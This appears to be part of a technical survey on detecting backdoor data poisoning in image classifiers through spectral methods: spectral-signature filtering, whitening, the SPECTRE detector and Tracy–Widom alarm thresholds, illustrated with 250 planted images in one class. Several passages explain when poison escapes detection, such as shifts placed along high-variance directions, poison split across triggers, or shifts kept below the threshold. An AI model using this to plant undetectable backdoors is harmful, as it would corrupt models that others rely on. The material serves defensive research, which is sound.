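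Each training example influences the eigenvector, which makes projections of training examples larger than those of new examples by a factor of 1+γ/ℓ. The gap between the groups and the noise around each mean both grow by this factor. At 6σ the factor is 1.48, so the gap grows from 4.15σ to 6.13σ and the standard deviation from σ to 1.48σ. A histogram of training scores will therefore look more spread out than one of new scores, but it will not separate the groups any better.

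### How many poisoned examples the filter removes

At a shift of 6σ, the clean group is centred at −0.20 and the poisoned group at 3.95, measured in standard deviations of the projections. Because the filter squares the projections, it deletes everything beyond some distance from zero on either side. A cut-off of 2.25 removes 136 clean examples (2.7%) and 239 poisoned ones (95.6%), for the required total of 375.

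The same calculation for other shifts gives the following.

| Shift | Overlap with the shift | Sample-side overlap ζ | Separation | Poisoned examples removed (of 250) | Clean examples removed (of 5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4σ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 357 |
| 4.5σ | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 42 | 333 |
| 5σ | 0.23 | 0.21 | 2.4 | 152 | 223 |
| 6σ | 0.48 | 0.44 | 4.15 | 239 | 136 |
| 8σ | 0.72 | 0.67 | 6.8 | 250 | 125 |

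At 4σ the filter removes 18 poisoned examples, about what deleting 375 examples at random would achieve, since 375 is 7.1% of the class. At 6σ it removes nearly all the poison. An inaccurate direction is enough for this, because projecting onto a direction 46 degrees away from the shift still keeps more than two thirds of it. By 8σ the filter catches essentially all the poison. Tran and colleagues' separation lemma requires a shift larger than 8σ, but it also covers data that are not Gaussian. In their runs with 250 planted images, one round of deletion left between 0 and 57 of them in the training set.

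The extra 125 deletions help more at 6σ than at 8σ. If the defender deleted only 250 examples at 6σ, they would catch 219 poisoned ones and lose 31 clean ones. The extra deletions catch 20 more poisoned examples but also remove 105 clean deer. This is probably worthwhile, since losing about a hundred clean examples from a class of 5,000 does less harm than leaving the poisoned ones in. At 8σ, the extra deletions remove almost only clean data.

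Running the filter a second time would not help in the 5σ case unless a retrained network gave the trigger a larger shift. The first round leaves 98 poisoned examples among 4,875. If their shift were still 5σ, the spike strength would be only 0.49, below the threshold of 0.92. The actual spike would be weaker still, because the poisoned examples that remain are the ones with the smallest projections. But a partial clean-up may be enough, because 98 poisoned images might be too few to install the backdoor. Tran and colleagues found that for two of their triggers, even 250 did not install it reliably.

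### Detecting poison and locating it

A single eigenvalue, which pools evidence from all 250 poisoned examples, can reveal whether a class contains poison. But identifying the poisoned examples requires a separate decision about each example, and more data does not reduce the noise in that example's own representation.

*Statistical Problems with Planted Structures* (2018) states that, for Gaussian clusters, spectral methods have the same threshold for detecting the clusters as for assigning points to them better than chance. Assigning every point correctly requires more separation. *Information-theoretic bounds and phase transitions in clustering, sparse PCA, and submatrix localization* (2016) notes that a fixed separation between clusters is too small for exact reconstruction, however many points there are.

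In low dimensions, it is fairly easy to detect that poison is present but harder to identify the poisoned examples. If the deer class had 256 dimensions instead of 4,096, the critical shift would fall to 2.2σ, and a shift of 3σ would be proportionally as far above the threshold as 6σ was before. The eigenvalue again leaves the band, and the overlap rises from 0.48 to 0.63. Yet the filter removes only 150 of the 250 poisoned examples, because the groups are just 2.4 standard deviations apart. Even a defender who knew the exact direction of the shift would catch only 193, because the two groups themselves overlap.

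If the eigenvalue is outside the band but the predicted separation is small, a defender who deletes the highest-scoring examples will leave much of the poison in place. Discarding the whole class, or going back to the source of the data, might be safer.

The chance-level result below 4.4σ applies to this particular filter. Lesieur, De Bacco and colleagues (2016), in *Phase transitions and optimal algorithms in high-dimensional Gaussian mixture clustering*, found a stronger result for two groups of equal size, using non-rigorous methods from statistical physics. Below the threshold, no algorithm can do better than chance in that case, even with unlimited computing time. A group that makes up 5% of the class is far smaller than the rest, so their result does not rule out other methods for finding weaker poison.

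### Comparison with clustering of unbalanced mixtures

Finding poisoned examples is a clustering problem with one very small cluster, and most of the theory of spectral clustering concerns clusters of similar size. The theorem of Lebeau and colleagues allows unequal sizes, but each class must keep a fixed share of the data as n grows. Their proof also requires every squared entry of the noiseless vector to be much smaller than 1/√n, so the number of poisoned examples must be much larger than √n. In the deer class, √n is 72, and the 250 poisoned examples are only moderately above that. The theorem does not cover an attack in which the number of poisoned examples stays fixed while the clean data grows.

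For strongly unbalanced mixtures, the available theorems give upper bounds on the error instead of exact limits. Dong, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) restate the standard guarantee for clustering after principal component analysis in *Kernelised covariance matrices, dimension reduction and imbalanced spectral clustering*. For two clusters, the guarantee requires ‖Δ‖/σ to be at least a constant times √((n+d)/m), where m is the number of points in the smaller cluster. For the deer class, the square root is 6.1. This is close to the shift at which the exact calculation predicts that the filter will catch nearly everything, but the theorem leaves the constant unspecified, so it can't predict how many examples the filter will remove.

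Dong and colleagues also warn that average error is misleading here, because it can be small even when a method misses the minority cluster completely, so they report the error in the worst cluster as well. For example, a filter that called every deer example clean would misclassify only 4.8% of them. The spectral filter makes 321 mistakes at 5σ (223 clean examples deleted and 98 poisoned ones kept), or 6.1%. Its average error is therefore higher than that of a filter that removes nothing, even though it removes most of the poison.

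Dong and colleagues trace the weakness of ordinary principal component analysis to the pairs of examples behind the covariance matrix, which equals half the average, over all pairs, of the difference between two examples multiplied by its own transpose. If both members of a pair belong to the same group, their difference contains no information about the shift. In the deer class, about 91% of pairs are same-group pairs. They therefore keep only pairs further apart than a cut-off, which should favour pairs with one member from each group.

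In simulations with 4,096 points in 128 dimensions, their method began to work at smaller separations than the standard one, and its advantage grew as the minority shrank from 512 points to 32. But distances between individual points are noisy, so the shift must be at least of order σd^(1/4) to tell the two kinds of pair apart. They find that this improves on the standard guarantee when √d is much smaller than n/m, ignoring constants and logarithms and assuming the minority is at least comparable in size to the dimension. The deer class meets neither condition, since √d is 64 and n/m is 21, and the 250 poisoned examples are far fewer than the 4,096 dimensions. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect an improvement there, unless a defender can first reduce the dimension without losing the shift.

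## Clean data with unequal variances and detectors that rescale them first

The calculations for the deer class have so far assumed that clean representations vary equally in all directions. In real classes, the top eigenvector may point along natural variation instead of the shift, and the spectral-signature filter will then delete unusual but clean deer images. Whitening solves this problem if the defender knows the covariance of the clean data, but that covariance is hard to estimate from a class that already contains poison.

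### A natural direction at the top

Suppose the deer class with 250 planted trucks and a shift of length 6 has a clean variance of 1 in every direction except one, perpendicular to the shift, where it is 25. The poison's spike strength is 1.63, so the true variance along the shift is 2.63. In the limit, two sample eigenvalues lie above the noise band, one at 25.8 for the natural direction and one at 3.89 for the poison. The band's upper edge stays at 3.55 because one direction out of 4,096 does not move it.

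The poison is therefore detectable, but it produces only the second-largest eigenvalue. The top eigenvector aligns with the natural direction and, in the limit, has no overlap with the shift. A filter that scores examples along the top eigenvector would catch about 18 of the 250 poisoned examples, the same as random deletion. It would have caught 239 if the variances had been equal.

More data would not help here, because even with unlimited examples the two eigenvalues would settle at 25 and 2.63. For the poison to produce the largest eigenvalue, the shift would have to be longer than 23. Merlevède, Najim and Tian (2018), in *Unbounded Largest Eigenvalue of Large Sample Covariance Matrices*, prove a more general result. If the largest true variance grows without limit while most of the others stay moderate, the ratio of the top sample eigenvalue to that variance tends to 1. The top eigenvalue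 then reflects the largest natural variance, whatever smaller spikes the data contain.

In this example, a defender could find the poison by also checking the second eigenvector. But an eigenvalue doesn't show whether it comes from poison or natural variation, and in a class with thirty natural directions of larger variance than the poison, the poison's direction would rank thirty-first.

### The generalized spiked model

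If many directions have large variances, the noise band itself changes. Bai and Yao (2008), in *Limit Theorems for Sample Eigenvalues in a Generalized Spiked Population Model*, extend Johnstone's model to cover this. They let the clean variances follow any bounded distribution H and add a fixed number of spikes, whose true variances must lie outside the set of values that H covers. The central formula is

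ψ(α) = α + γα × the average of t/(α−t).

Here α is the true variance along a spiked direction, including whatever the poison adds. The average runs over the clean variances t, distributed according to H, and γ is the aspect ratio. The function ψ turns a true variance into the limiting position of a sample eigenvalue, but only where its slope is positive. The slope is

ψ′(α) = 1 − γ × the average of t²/(α−t)².

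If ψ′(α) is positive, the spike produces a separate eigenvalue at ψ(α). Otherwise, the eigenvalue ends up inside the noise band or at one of its edges. Bai and Yao prove this using Silverstein and Choi's earlier result that the positive values ψ takes where its slope is positive are exactly the positive numbers outside the band.

The subtracted term in the slope is large when many clean variances lie close to α, so a spike must be far enough from them to produce a separate eigenvalue. The term is also proportional to γ, so for a fixed α outside the clean variances, enough data will always produce a separate eigenvalue, though not necessarily the largest one. When every t is 1 and α is 1+ℓ, the formula gives (1+ℓ)(1+γ/ℓ) and the slope is 1−γ/ℓ², which is positive when ℓ exceeds the BBP threshold √γ.

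In Bai and Yao's example, γ = 0.3 and the clean variances are split equally among 1, 4 and 10. The noise fills two bands, from 0.32 to 1.37 and from 1.67 to 18.00. The slope is positive for true variances below 0.63, between 1.40 and 2.57, and above 13.19. The lowest range does not matter here because poison only adds variance. Suppose an attacker's shift lies along a direction with a clean variance of 1. As the attack gets stronger, the eigenvalue behaves as follows.

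| True variance along the shift | Limit of the sample eigenvalue | Separate? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.55, in the gap between the bands | Yes |
| 3 | 1.67, the lower edge of the upper band | No |
| 5 | Inside the upper band | No |
| 12 | 18.00, the top edge | No |
| 15 | 18.65 | Yes |

So a stronger attack is not always easier to detect. The poison is visible at a variance of 2, hidden at 5 and visible again at 15. At 12 it has more variance than any clean direction but still does not separate. At 2 it separates, but in the gap, so a defender who checks only the largest eigenvalue would miss it. Real data may not have a gap. If the clean variances filled the whole range from 1 to 10, a direction with a true variance of 5 would not count as a spike under Bai and Yao's definition.

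### Whitening with the true clean covariance

Whitening replaces each example x with Σ_clean^(−1/2)(x−μ), where μ and Σ_clean are the mean and covariance of the clean data. When the clean variances lie along the coordinate axes, this just divides each coordinate by its clean standard deviation. The clean covariance becomes the identity matrix, so clean data have variance 1 in every direction. The shift becomes Σ_clean^(−1/2)Δ, and its length is the whitened shift ρ. If the poisoned examples have the same covariance as the clean ones, the covariance of the whole class is now the identity plus a single spike of strength

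ℓ = ε(1−ε)ρ².

This is the equal-variance model with ρ in place of ‖Δ‖/σ, so all the earlier results carry over. The critical shift of 4.4σ for the deer class becomes a critical ρ of 4.4.

ρ² is the sum of the squared components of the shift along the clean eigenvectors, each divided by the clean variance in that direction. In the example with one clean variance of 25, the shift lies along a direction of variance 1, so ρ is 6. Whitening shrinks the natural direction to variance 1, which leaves the poison's eigenvalue of 3.89 as the only one above the edge, and the filter again catches 239 poisoned examples. But if the shift lay along the natural direction, ρ would be 6/5 = 1.2, and the poison would be far below the threshold.

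How much whitening helps therefore depends on the direction of the shift. For a shift in a random direction, Leeb and Romanov (2018), in *Optimal spectral shrinkage and PCA with heteroscedastic noise*, prove that whitening increases a natural measure of the signal-to-noise ratio and improves the estimate of the direction. The ratio increases because whitening multiplies the squared length of a random shift by the average of 1/t, where t is the clean variance, and this average is never less than 1 divided by the average of t. With clean variances of 1, 4 and 10 in equal shares, the two numbers are 0.45 and 0.2, so whitening raises the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 2.25.

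An attacker who can choose the direction of the shift might make whitening hurt detection by picking a direction in which clean data vary a lot. In the same example, a shift along a direction with a clean variance of 10 produces a separate eigenvalue in the raw data once the true variance exceeds 13.19. After whitening, the spike strength must exceed √0.3, or 0.548, which corresponds to a true variance of 15.48. Whitening makes detection somewhat less sensitive in the directions where clean data vary most and much more sensitive elsewhere. This helped against the attacks that Hayase and colleagues tested, because the poison mostly lay in directions where the clean data vary little.

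### The cost of estimating the covariance from clean examples

In practice the defender has to estimate Σ_clean. The simplest case is a defender with a separate set of m examples known to be clean, who whitens the suspect class with their sample covariance. Signal processing has an equivalent problem, in which engineers record background noise before a signal arrives and use the recording to whiten later measurements. Nadakuditi and Silverstein (2009), in *Fundamental limit of sample generalized eigenvalue based detection of signals in noise*, found the detection threshold for Gaussian data. Wang and Yao (2015), in *Extreme eigenvalues of large-dimensional spiked Fisher matrices with application*, proved it without the Gaussian assumption and put it in a simpler form. (A Fisher matrix is one sample covariance matrix multiplied by the inverse of another.)

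Let c = d/n for the class under inspection and y = d/m for the clean reference set. A spike of strength ℓ produces a separate eigenvalue only if

1+ℓ > (1+√(c+y−cy))/(1−y).

The upper edge of the noise band is the square of the right-hand side. As m grows, y tends to zero and the condition becomes ℓ > √c, the usual threshold. As m falls towards d, y approaches 1 and the threshold goes to infinity. If there are fewer reference examples than dimensions, the reference covariance has no inverse, so the method cannot run.

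For the deer class, the formula gives the following.

| Clean reference examples | Upper edge of the noise band | Critical whitened shift ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance known exactly | 3.55 | 4.4 |
| 40,960 | 4.44 | 4.9 |
| 20,480 | 5.69 | 5.5 |
| 8,192 | 15.1 | 8.0 |
| 5,000 | 120 | 14.8 |

A reference set as large as the whole clean deer class would more than triple the critical shift, because a sample covariance matrix of 5,000 points in 4,096 dimensions has some eigenvalues close to zero by chance. Whitening divides by the square roots of these eigenvalues, so it greatly stretches some ordinary directions. Gavish, Leeb and Romanov (2022), in *Matrix Denoising with Partial Noise Statistics*, describe this as extra noise that whitening injects into the data. They study the related task of recovering a low-rank signal from noise, and find that whitening beats methods that ignore the reference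 set once the set is large enough. In their experiments, the advantage was greatest in high dimensions with very unequal noise variances.

Whitening can make detection worse, as the example with a single clean variance of 25 shows. At a shift of 6, a defender with 8,192 reference examples would miss the poison after whitening because the critical ρ is 8.0. The defender could still find it along the second eigenvector of the raw data. With 20,480 reference examples, the defender could find the poison after whitening.

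Wang and Yao assume that the spiked coordinates are uncorrelated with the others. According to *Generalized Four Moment Theorem with an application to the CLT* (2019), this is uncommon in practice. A later result by Hou and colleagues removes the assumption. The reference examples must also have the same covariance as the clean examples in the suspect class, which is a more serious concern for poisoned data. If the network trained on the suspect class but not on the reference set, its representations of the two may differ even without any poison.

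Whitening needs far fewer reference examples in a lower dimension. If the defender projects both sets onto 50 fixed directions, 5,000 reference examples are enough to lower the critical ρ from 14.8 to 1.8. This only helps if the 50 directions retain most of the shift, and finding most of the individual poisoned examples would still take a ρ of about 4 or more.

### Whitening with the contaminated covariance

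In the threat model of Tran and colleagues and Hayase and colleagues, the defender has no clean reference set. It may seem natural to whiten the class with its own sample covariance matrix S instead. But the covariance of the whitened data is then

S^(−1/2) S S^(−1/2) = I,

the identity matrix. Every eigenvalue is exactly 1, with or without poison, so there is no top eigenvector to use. The poison contributed to S, and whitening divides that contribution out along with everything else.

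In *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) use this to argue for robust estimation. (In federated learning, many users train a shared model without handing over their data.) In the paper's example, clean data have variance σ² in every direction except one, u, where the variance is much smaller. The attacker puts all the poisoned examples at a single point along u.

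Without whitening, increasing σ² can make the defender fail. The top eigenvector becomes almost perpendicular to u, so the poisoned examples project close to the centre of the clean ones. The filter then deletes only clean examples, which raises the poisoned share of the class. If the defender whitens with the sample covariance, all directions have the same variance, so the top eigenvector is effectively a random direction. In d dimensions, its overlap with u is typically about 1/d, or 1/4,096 for the deer class.

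Whitening is reversible, so it cannot remove all trace of the poison. When the contaminated covariance is used for whitening and there are many more examples than dimensions, the distance between the two group means falls from ρ to ρ/√(1+ℓ), and the standard deviation within each group along the whitened shift falls by the same factor. For the deer class with ρ = 6, the means are 3.7 apart and the standard deviation along the shift is 0.62, so the groups are still six standard deviations apart. A defender who knew the direction could separate them as well as before. But variance no longer identifies the direction, because the variance within the groups and the variance between them now add up to exactly 1, as in every other direction.

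An ablation by Hayase and colleagues only partly fits this picture. They replaced the robust covariance in SPECTRE, their detector, with the ordinary sample covariance. With 125 poisoned images carrying one of two periodic patterns, this version removed none of them, while the full detector removed 124. With 250 poisoned images that each had a single altered pixel, it removed 203 and the full detector removed 249. In one clean-label attack, both versions removed all 250 poisoned images.

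SPECTRE's partial successes probably occur because it doesn't score examples by the top eigenvector alone. When all the eigenvalues are equal, its score weights all directions equally and probably behaves much like the squared length of the whitened example. Poisoned examples are still somewhat longer than clean ones. With 250 poisoned examples among 5,250, their mean squared length exceeds that of clean examples by at most about 20 if the two groups have the same covariance. In 50 dimensions, the squared lengths of clean Gaussian examples have a standard deviation of 10, so length helps identify poisoned examples, but not reliably.

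### The SPECTRE algorithm

SPECTRE (Spectral Poison Excision Through Robust Estimation) estimates the clean covariance from the contaminated class. It takes the target class's representations, a number of dimensions k and an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples. It then runs as follows.

1. Centre the representations and project them onto their top k singular directions.
2. Estimate the mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ of the clean examples in these k dimensions, using an estimator designed to tolerate contamination.
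3. Whiten all the projected examples, clean and poisoned, with μ̂ and Σ̂.
4. Give each whitened example a quantum-entropy score.
5. Delete the highest-scoring examples and retrain, as in the spectral-signature algorithm.

The second step must avoid whitening with a covariance distorted by the poisoned examples. Hayase and colleagues use a robust estimator by Diakonikolas and colleagues, which has guarantees for Gaussian data. It first splits the examples into two halves, pairs each example in one half with an example in the other, subtracts one from the other and divides by √2. These scaled differences have mean zero and the same covariance as the original data, so the method can estimate the covariance before the mean. However, pairing raises the contaminated fraction. When 4.8% of examples are poisoned, about 9% of the differences involve at least one of them.

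The estimator then computes the ordinary covariance of these differences, poison included. It discards implausibly long differences and looks for a quadratic function of the coordinates that varies much more across the data than it would for Gaussian data with the same covariance. If it finds one, it deletes the differences with the most extreme values of that function, recomputes the covariance and searches again. When it finds no such function, it returns the current covariance.

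This search works where the eigenvalues fail because the variance of a quadratic function depends on fourth moments. Contaminated whitening makes the variance the same in every direction, but a small distant group still gives the data heavier tails along the shift. For the deer class with ρ = 6, the fourth moment of the differences along the shift is about twice what it would be for Gaussian data of the same variance.

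Estimating fourth moments takes much more data than estimating variances, so the first step reduces the dimension. A quadratic function has 8.4 million coefficients in 4,096 dimensions but only 1,275 in 50.

Once it has the covariance, the estimator whitens the original examples and finds their mean with a similar filter, this time checking for directions with too much variance. The error in the covariance estimate, measured in whitened coordinates, must be small compared with the spike strength ε(1−ε)ρ² for the top eigenvector to find the poison, so a weaker attack requires a better estimate.

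### The quantum-entropy score

After whitening, the obvious score is the squared projection on the top eigenvector, as in the method of Tran and colleagues. The squared length of the whitened example is another option, since clean examples should now have similar lengths. Hayase and colleagues found that either can fail, and adapted a score by Dong, Hopkins and Li that lies between the two. For a whitened example h̃, the score is

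τ = h̃ᵀQh̃ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(β(Σ̃−I)/(‖Σ̃‖−1)).

Here Σ̃ is the average of h̃h̃ᵀ over all the whitened examples, ‖Σ̃‖ is its largest eigenvalue, Tr(Q) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Q, and β is a parameter that the defender sets (Hayase and colleagues call it α). The exponential is a matrix exponential, so Q has the same eigenvectors as Σ̃, and each eigenvalue λ of Σ̃ becomes exp(β(λ−1)/(‖Σ̃‖−1)). The name refers to quantum entropy because Q/Tr(Q) solves an optimisation problem with a penalty based on it.

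The score is a weighted average of the example's squared coordinates along the eigenvectors of Σ̃. A direction with eigenvalue 1, which clean data should produce, gets a weight of 1 before normalisation. The top direction gets e^β, which is about 54.6 at β = 4, the value the researchers used throughout.

- At β = 0, all directions have equal weight, and the score is the squared length divided by k.
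- As β goes to infinity, all the weight moves to the top direction, and the score becomes the squared projection on the top eigenvector.

Suppose k is 50 and one direction has a larger eigenvalue while the other 49 have eigenvalues of 1. At β = 4, the top direction has 53% of the total weight. If the attacker uses two triggers that produce two equally large eigenvalues, each of those two directions has 35%. The score then covers both groups of poisoned examples, whereas a single eigenvector could miss much of the poison.

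Scoring by squared length fails when the signature is weak and confined to one direction, because the other directions add noise to the score. In a test with 62 poisoned images split among three triggers, scoring by squared length left 22 of them in the training set, while scoring by the top eigenvector and the quantum-entropy score each left 5.

The top eigenvector failed in a different test, with 500 images and one trigger. It left 118 poisoned images, compared with 3 for squared length and none for the quantum-entropy score. Hayase and colleagues attribute this to the poisoned examples' own scatter, which was large in many directions after whitening. The top eigenvector was 35.7 degrees away from the line between the group means, a much larger error than sampling noise would normally cause with so few dimensions and so strong an attack.

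The equal-variance model leaves out the case where poisoned examples are much more scattered than clean ones. The effect of their scatter is negligible when they are as tightly grouped as clean examples, but not in this case. The theoretical analysis of SPECTRE by Wang, Hayase and colleagues rules this case out by assuming that, after whitening, poisoned examples vary less than clean ones in every direction.

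### Choosing the number of dimensions

The projection in the first step keeps the k directions in which the raw data vary most, although SPECTRE is meant to find poison in directions where they vary little. If k is too small, the projection discards the poison's shift before whitening can amplify it. In the example with one clean variance of 25, the poison has the second-largest eigenvalue, so k = 2 would be enough. When the clean data have many large variances, k must be much larger.

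A large k can also cause errors because it includes lower-variance directions, where Hayase and colleagues found that clean representations have heavy tails. The robust estimator detects such departures from Gaussian data, so it can flag clean examples as poison. Its accuracy also falls as the number of dimensions grows. No single value of k worked in all their tests. One clean-label attack with 500 images required k to be at most about 55, while an attack with 31 images and two triggers required at least about 85.

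They therefore choose k from the data. For each candidate value, the algorithm runs SPECTRE, deletes the examples it flags and computes the covariance of the rest. It then whitens the whole class, including the flagged examples, with that covariance and records the mean quantum-entropy score. It selects the k with the highest mean. If the deletions were correct, the remaining covariance is clean, so the poisoned examples stand out strongly and raise the mean. If SPECTRE deleted clean examples instead, the poison still contributes to the covariance, and whitening suppresses the poison's signal as before.

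To identify the target class, the algorithm runs the same procedure on every class and picks the one with the highest mean score. It therefore always returns a class, even when the training set contains no poison.

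## Setting an alarm level from random fluctuations of the largest eigenvalue

SPECTRE always returns a target class, even when the training set contains no poison, and the spectral-signature algorithm deletes examples from every class. Neither tests whether the data are poisoned. Such a test requires knowing how far above the noise band an eigenvalue must lie to count as evidence. If clean data vary equally in all directions, random matrix theory can be used to calculate this threshold precisely. For the deer class, the largest eigenvalue would exceed 3.554 in about 5% of clean samples, and a shift of 5σ would raise it above that level about 97% of the time. But the margin is so narrow that slightly unequal variances are enough to cause a false alarm.

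### The Tracy–Widom law

The largest eigenvalue of pure noise converges to the upper edge of the band, but in any finite sample it misses the edge by a small random amount. Johnstone found the distribution of this error for real Gaussian data. With a noise variance of 1, multiply the largest eigenvalue by n, subtract

μ = (√(n−1) + √d)²

and divide by

s = (√(n−1) + √d) × (1/√(n−1) + 1/√d)^(1/3).

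As n and d grow, the result follows the Tracy–Widom law, which Tracy and Widom had earlier found for a different kind of random matrix. Its definition involves a nonlinear differential equation, but a defender can look up its percentiles in a table, as with the normal distribution. It has a mean of −1.21, a standard deviation of 1.27 and a longer right tail.

For the deer class, with n = 5,250 and d = 4,096, dividing μ and s by n gives a centre of 3.546 and a scale of 0.0080. The largest eigenvalue of clean data would therefore average about 3.537, slightly inside the band, with a standard deviation of 0.010. It fluctuates less than the sample variance along a direction fixed in advance, which has a standard deviation of about 0.020.

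The scale of the largest eigenvalue's fluctuations shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3), faster than the n^(−1/2) of ordinary averages. Johnstone gives a heuristic reason. The density of eigenvalues falls to zero at the upper edge of the spectrum like the square root of the distance from it, so the expected number of eigenvalues within a distance t of the edge is proportional to n × t^(3/2). That number is about 1 when t is of order n^(−2/3), so the typical gap between the largest few eigenvalues is also of that order.

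The approximation is accurate even for small matrices. In Johnstone's simulations with 10,000 random matrices of each size, the 95th percentile of the law exceeded 94.8% of the largest eigenvalues from 5 × 5 data and 95.0% of those from 100 × 100 data. *On the largest eigenvalue of Wishart matrices with identity covariance* (El Karoui, 2008) proves that the same constants work when either n or d becomes far larger than the other, so a defender could also use them for a small class with very long representations.

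### Cutoffs for one class and for ten

A defender chooses a false-alarm rate, finds the matching percentile and converts it to an eigenvalue cutoff. Only the deer class has the 250 extra images, so the nine clean classes need their own cutoffs.

| False-alarm rate per class | Tracy–Widom percentile | Cutoff with 5,250 examples | Cutoff with 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.98 | 3.554 | 3.637 |
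| 1% | 2.02 | 3.563 | 3.646 |
| 0.5% | 2.42 | 3.566 | 3.649 |
| 0.1% | 3.27 | 3.573 | 3.656 |

A defender who applied the deer cutoffs to every class would raise an alarm for all nine clean classes, because their largest eigenvalues would average about 3.62.

Testing ten clean classes at 5% each gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% rate by the number of tests. At 0.5% per class, the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%, and the deer cutoff rises only from 3.554 to 3.566. Geneticists already apply this correction to the Tracy–Widom test, for example in *Bonobos Fall within the Genomic Variation of Chimpanzees*.

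### How often the test detects poison

Above the threshold, the outlying eigenvalue has its own random error. Bai and Yao (2008), in *Central limit theorems for eigenvalues in a spiked population model*, proved that this error is Gaussian in the limit when the data have a single spike. If the data are also Gaussian, its variance is

2(1+ℓ)²(1−γ/ℓ²)/n,

in units where σ = 1, a formula that Paul had found earlier. For the deer class, the standard deviation is 0.026 at a shift of 5σ and 0.043 at 6σ.

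The outlier at 5σ is centred at 3.602, which is 1.8 standard deviations above the 5% cutoff, so the test detects the poison about 97% of the time. With the cutoff for ten classes, the detection rate falls to about 92%. At 6σ the outlier is centred at 3.891, more than seven standard deviations above either cutoff, so the test almost always detects the poison.

A poisoned class isn't Gaussian along the shift, because it consists of two groups. Bai and Yao's general formula has an extra term for this. If the attacker poisoned each example independently with probability ε, the standard deviation at 5σ would rise to 0.036, because the number of poisoned examples would vary by chance. When the attacker plants exactly 250, the standard deviation is about 0.025, so the estimates of 97% and 92% hardly change.

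At 5σ, then, a defender gets a reliable alarm even though the spectral-signature filter would miss about 40% of the poison.

### Near and below the threshold

If the spike is below the threshold, the largest eigenvalue has the same limiting distribution as it would without any poison, so the chance of an alarm is the false-alarm rate. *Asymptotic power of sphericity tests for high-dimensional data* (2013) confirms this for tests of the Tracy–Widom type, and finds that a likelihood-ratio test using all the eigenvalues does better.

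The change from one behaviour to the other is gradual in a finite sample. Baik and colleagues found a family of intermediate laws for complex data, and Bloemendal and Virág (2010), in *Limits of spiked random matrices I*, proved that such laws also exist for real data with one spike. The intermediate laws apply when the spike strength is within about n^(−1/3) of the threshold. In the deer class, this means strengths roughly between 0.80 and 0.97, or shifts between 4.2σ and 4.6σ. At 4.5σ the limit theorem puts the outlier at 3.548, which is outside the band but below the 5% cutoff.

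Baik (2005), in *Painlevé formulas of the limiting distributions for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, computed how far a spike exactly at the threshold moves the largest eigenvalue. In units of the Tracy–Widom scale, the mean rises from −1.77 to −0.49, while the standard deviation is around 1. By Baik's formulas, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect such a spike a little under 40% of the time, and a single alarm from such a spike would be weak evidence. These figures are for complex data, but those for real-valued data are probably similar.

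The same calculations suggest that dividing the poison among several triggers helps an attacker less than the limit theorems imply. With two spikes at the threshold, the mean rises to 0.54, and a 5% test would raise an alarm about three quarters of the time. The two perpendicular triggers in the earlier deer-class example have strengths of 0.82 and 0.86, both within the intermediate range, so the test would still have some chance of detecting them. *Limits of spiked random matrices II* (Bloemendal and Virág, 2011) extends the real-data laws to several spikes.

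### What breaks the calibration

The cutoffs above assume that the defender knows σ. An error of 1.6% in the noise variance moves the edge by as much as the gap between the edge and the outlier at 5σ. This is a minor problem if all the variances are equal, because the defender can then estimate σ² by averaging all 4,096 eigenvalues, typically to within 0.03%. The poison raises the average by about the same amount.

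Unequal variances are much more harmful. Suppose that half the directions in a clean class have a variance of 0.9 and the other half 1.1, which is far more even than real representations are. The average is still 1, but by the formula for the generalized spiked model the edge moves from 3.547 to 3.586. This shift is nearly five times the Tracy–Widom scale and puts the edge well above the cutoff for ten classes, so this clean class would almost certainly trigger an alarm.

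Johnstone used the Tracy–Widom law to test eigenvalues from speech recordings. He set aside the three obvious outliers and estimated the noise variance from the remaining eigenvalues. The fourth eigenvalue was 3,447, far above the 99th percentile of about 1,768, and the same argument applied down to the twelfth. He concluded that the variances were not equal. In a search for poison, these results would have been false alarms.

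Whitening with an estimated covariance doesn't rescue these cutoffs, because it moves the edge of the band.

When data have heavy tails, a single clean example can cause a false alarm. Bai and colleagues showed that the largest eigenvalue of noise converges to the edge only if the entries have a finite fourth moment. If a few examples are unusually long, each may produce its own outlier. Swapping the roles of examples and dimensions in the threshold formula shows that this happens when an example's squared length exceeds 1+√(n/d) times the typical value. For the deer class this factor is 2.13, so one clean photograph whose representation is 46% longer than usual is enough. A defender could probably recognise this case, because the matching sample-side vector would have one very large entry, whereas poison would spread over 250 entries.

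Natural subgroups are harder to rule out because they produce true spikes, just as poison does. If a clean class of 5,000 deer images is split evenly between snow and grass backgrounds, a difference of 1.9σ between the group means is enough to produce a separate eigenvalue. For a subgroup of 500, the difference must be 3.2σ. The test then correctly rejects the hypothesis of pure noise, but it doesn't show whether anyone tampered with the data. More data makes this problem worse because the threshold falls and weaker natural differences become significant.

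### The test in population genetics

*Population Structure and Eigenanalysis* (Patterson, Price and Reich, 2006) proposed using the Tracy–Widom test to decide whether a sample of people comes from one population or several, and geneticists have used it since. Their problem is very close to the defender's. Each person is a row in a matrix, each genetic marker is a column, and a subgroup with slightly different gene frequencies adds a spike.

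"Population Structure and Eigenanalysis" scales the eigenvalues to have a fixed sum, which removes the unknown noise level, and proves that this doesn't affect the limiting law. Neighbouring genetic markers tend to be inherited together, so the paper also replaces the number of markers with a smaller "effective" number, estimated from the sum of the eigenvalues and the sum of their squares. If the largest eigenvalue is significant, the method tests the next one as though the largest were not there, and continues until it reaches one that is not significant. Johnstone had shown that this procedure is conservative.

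The false-alarm rates matched the law well in 1,000 simulations with 100 people and 5,000 markers, and in 1,000 more with 200 people and 50,000 markers, although genotypes take only three values and are far from Gaussian. For two subpopulations of equal size, the threshold depends only on the number of people times the number of markers. When that product was about a million, simulated populations below the predicted level of divergence gave no significant results, while those above it tended to give overwhelmingly significant ones. STRUCTURE, a popular clustering program that uses a very different method, began to succeed at about the same level of divergence.

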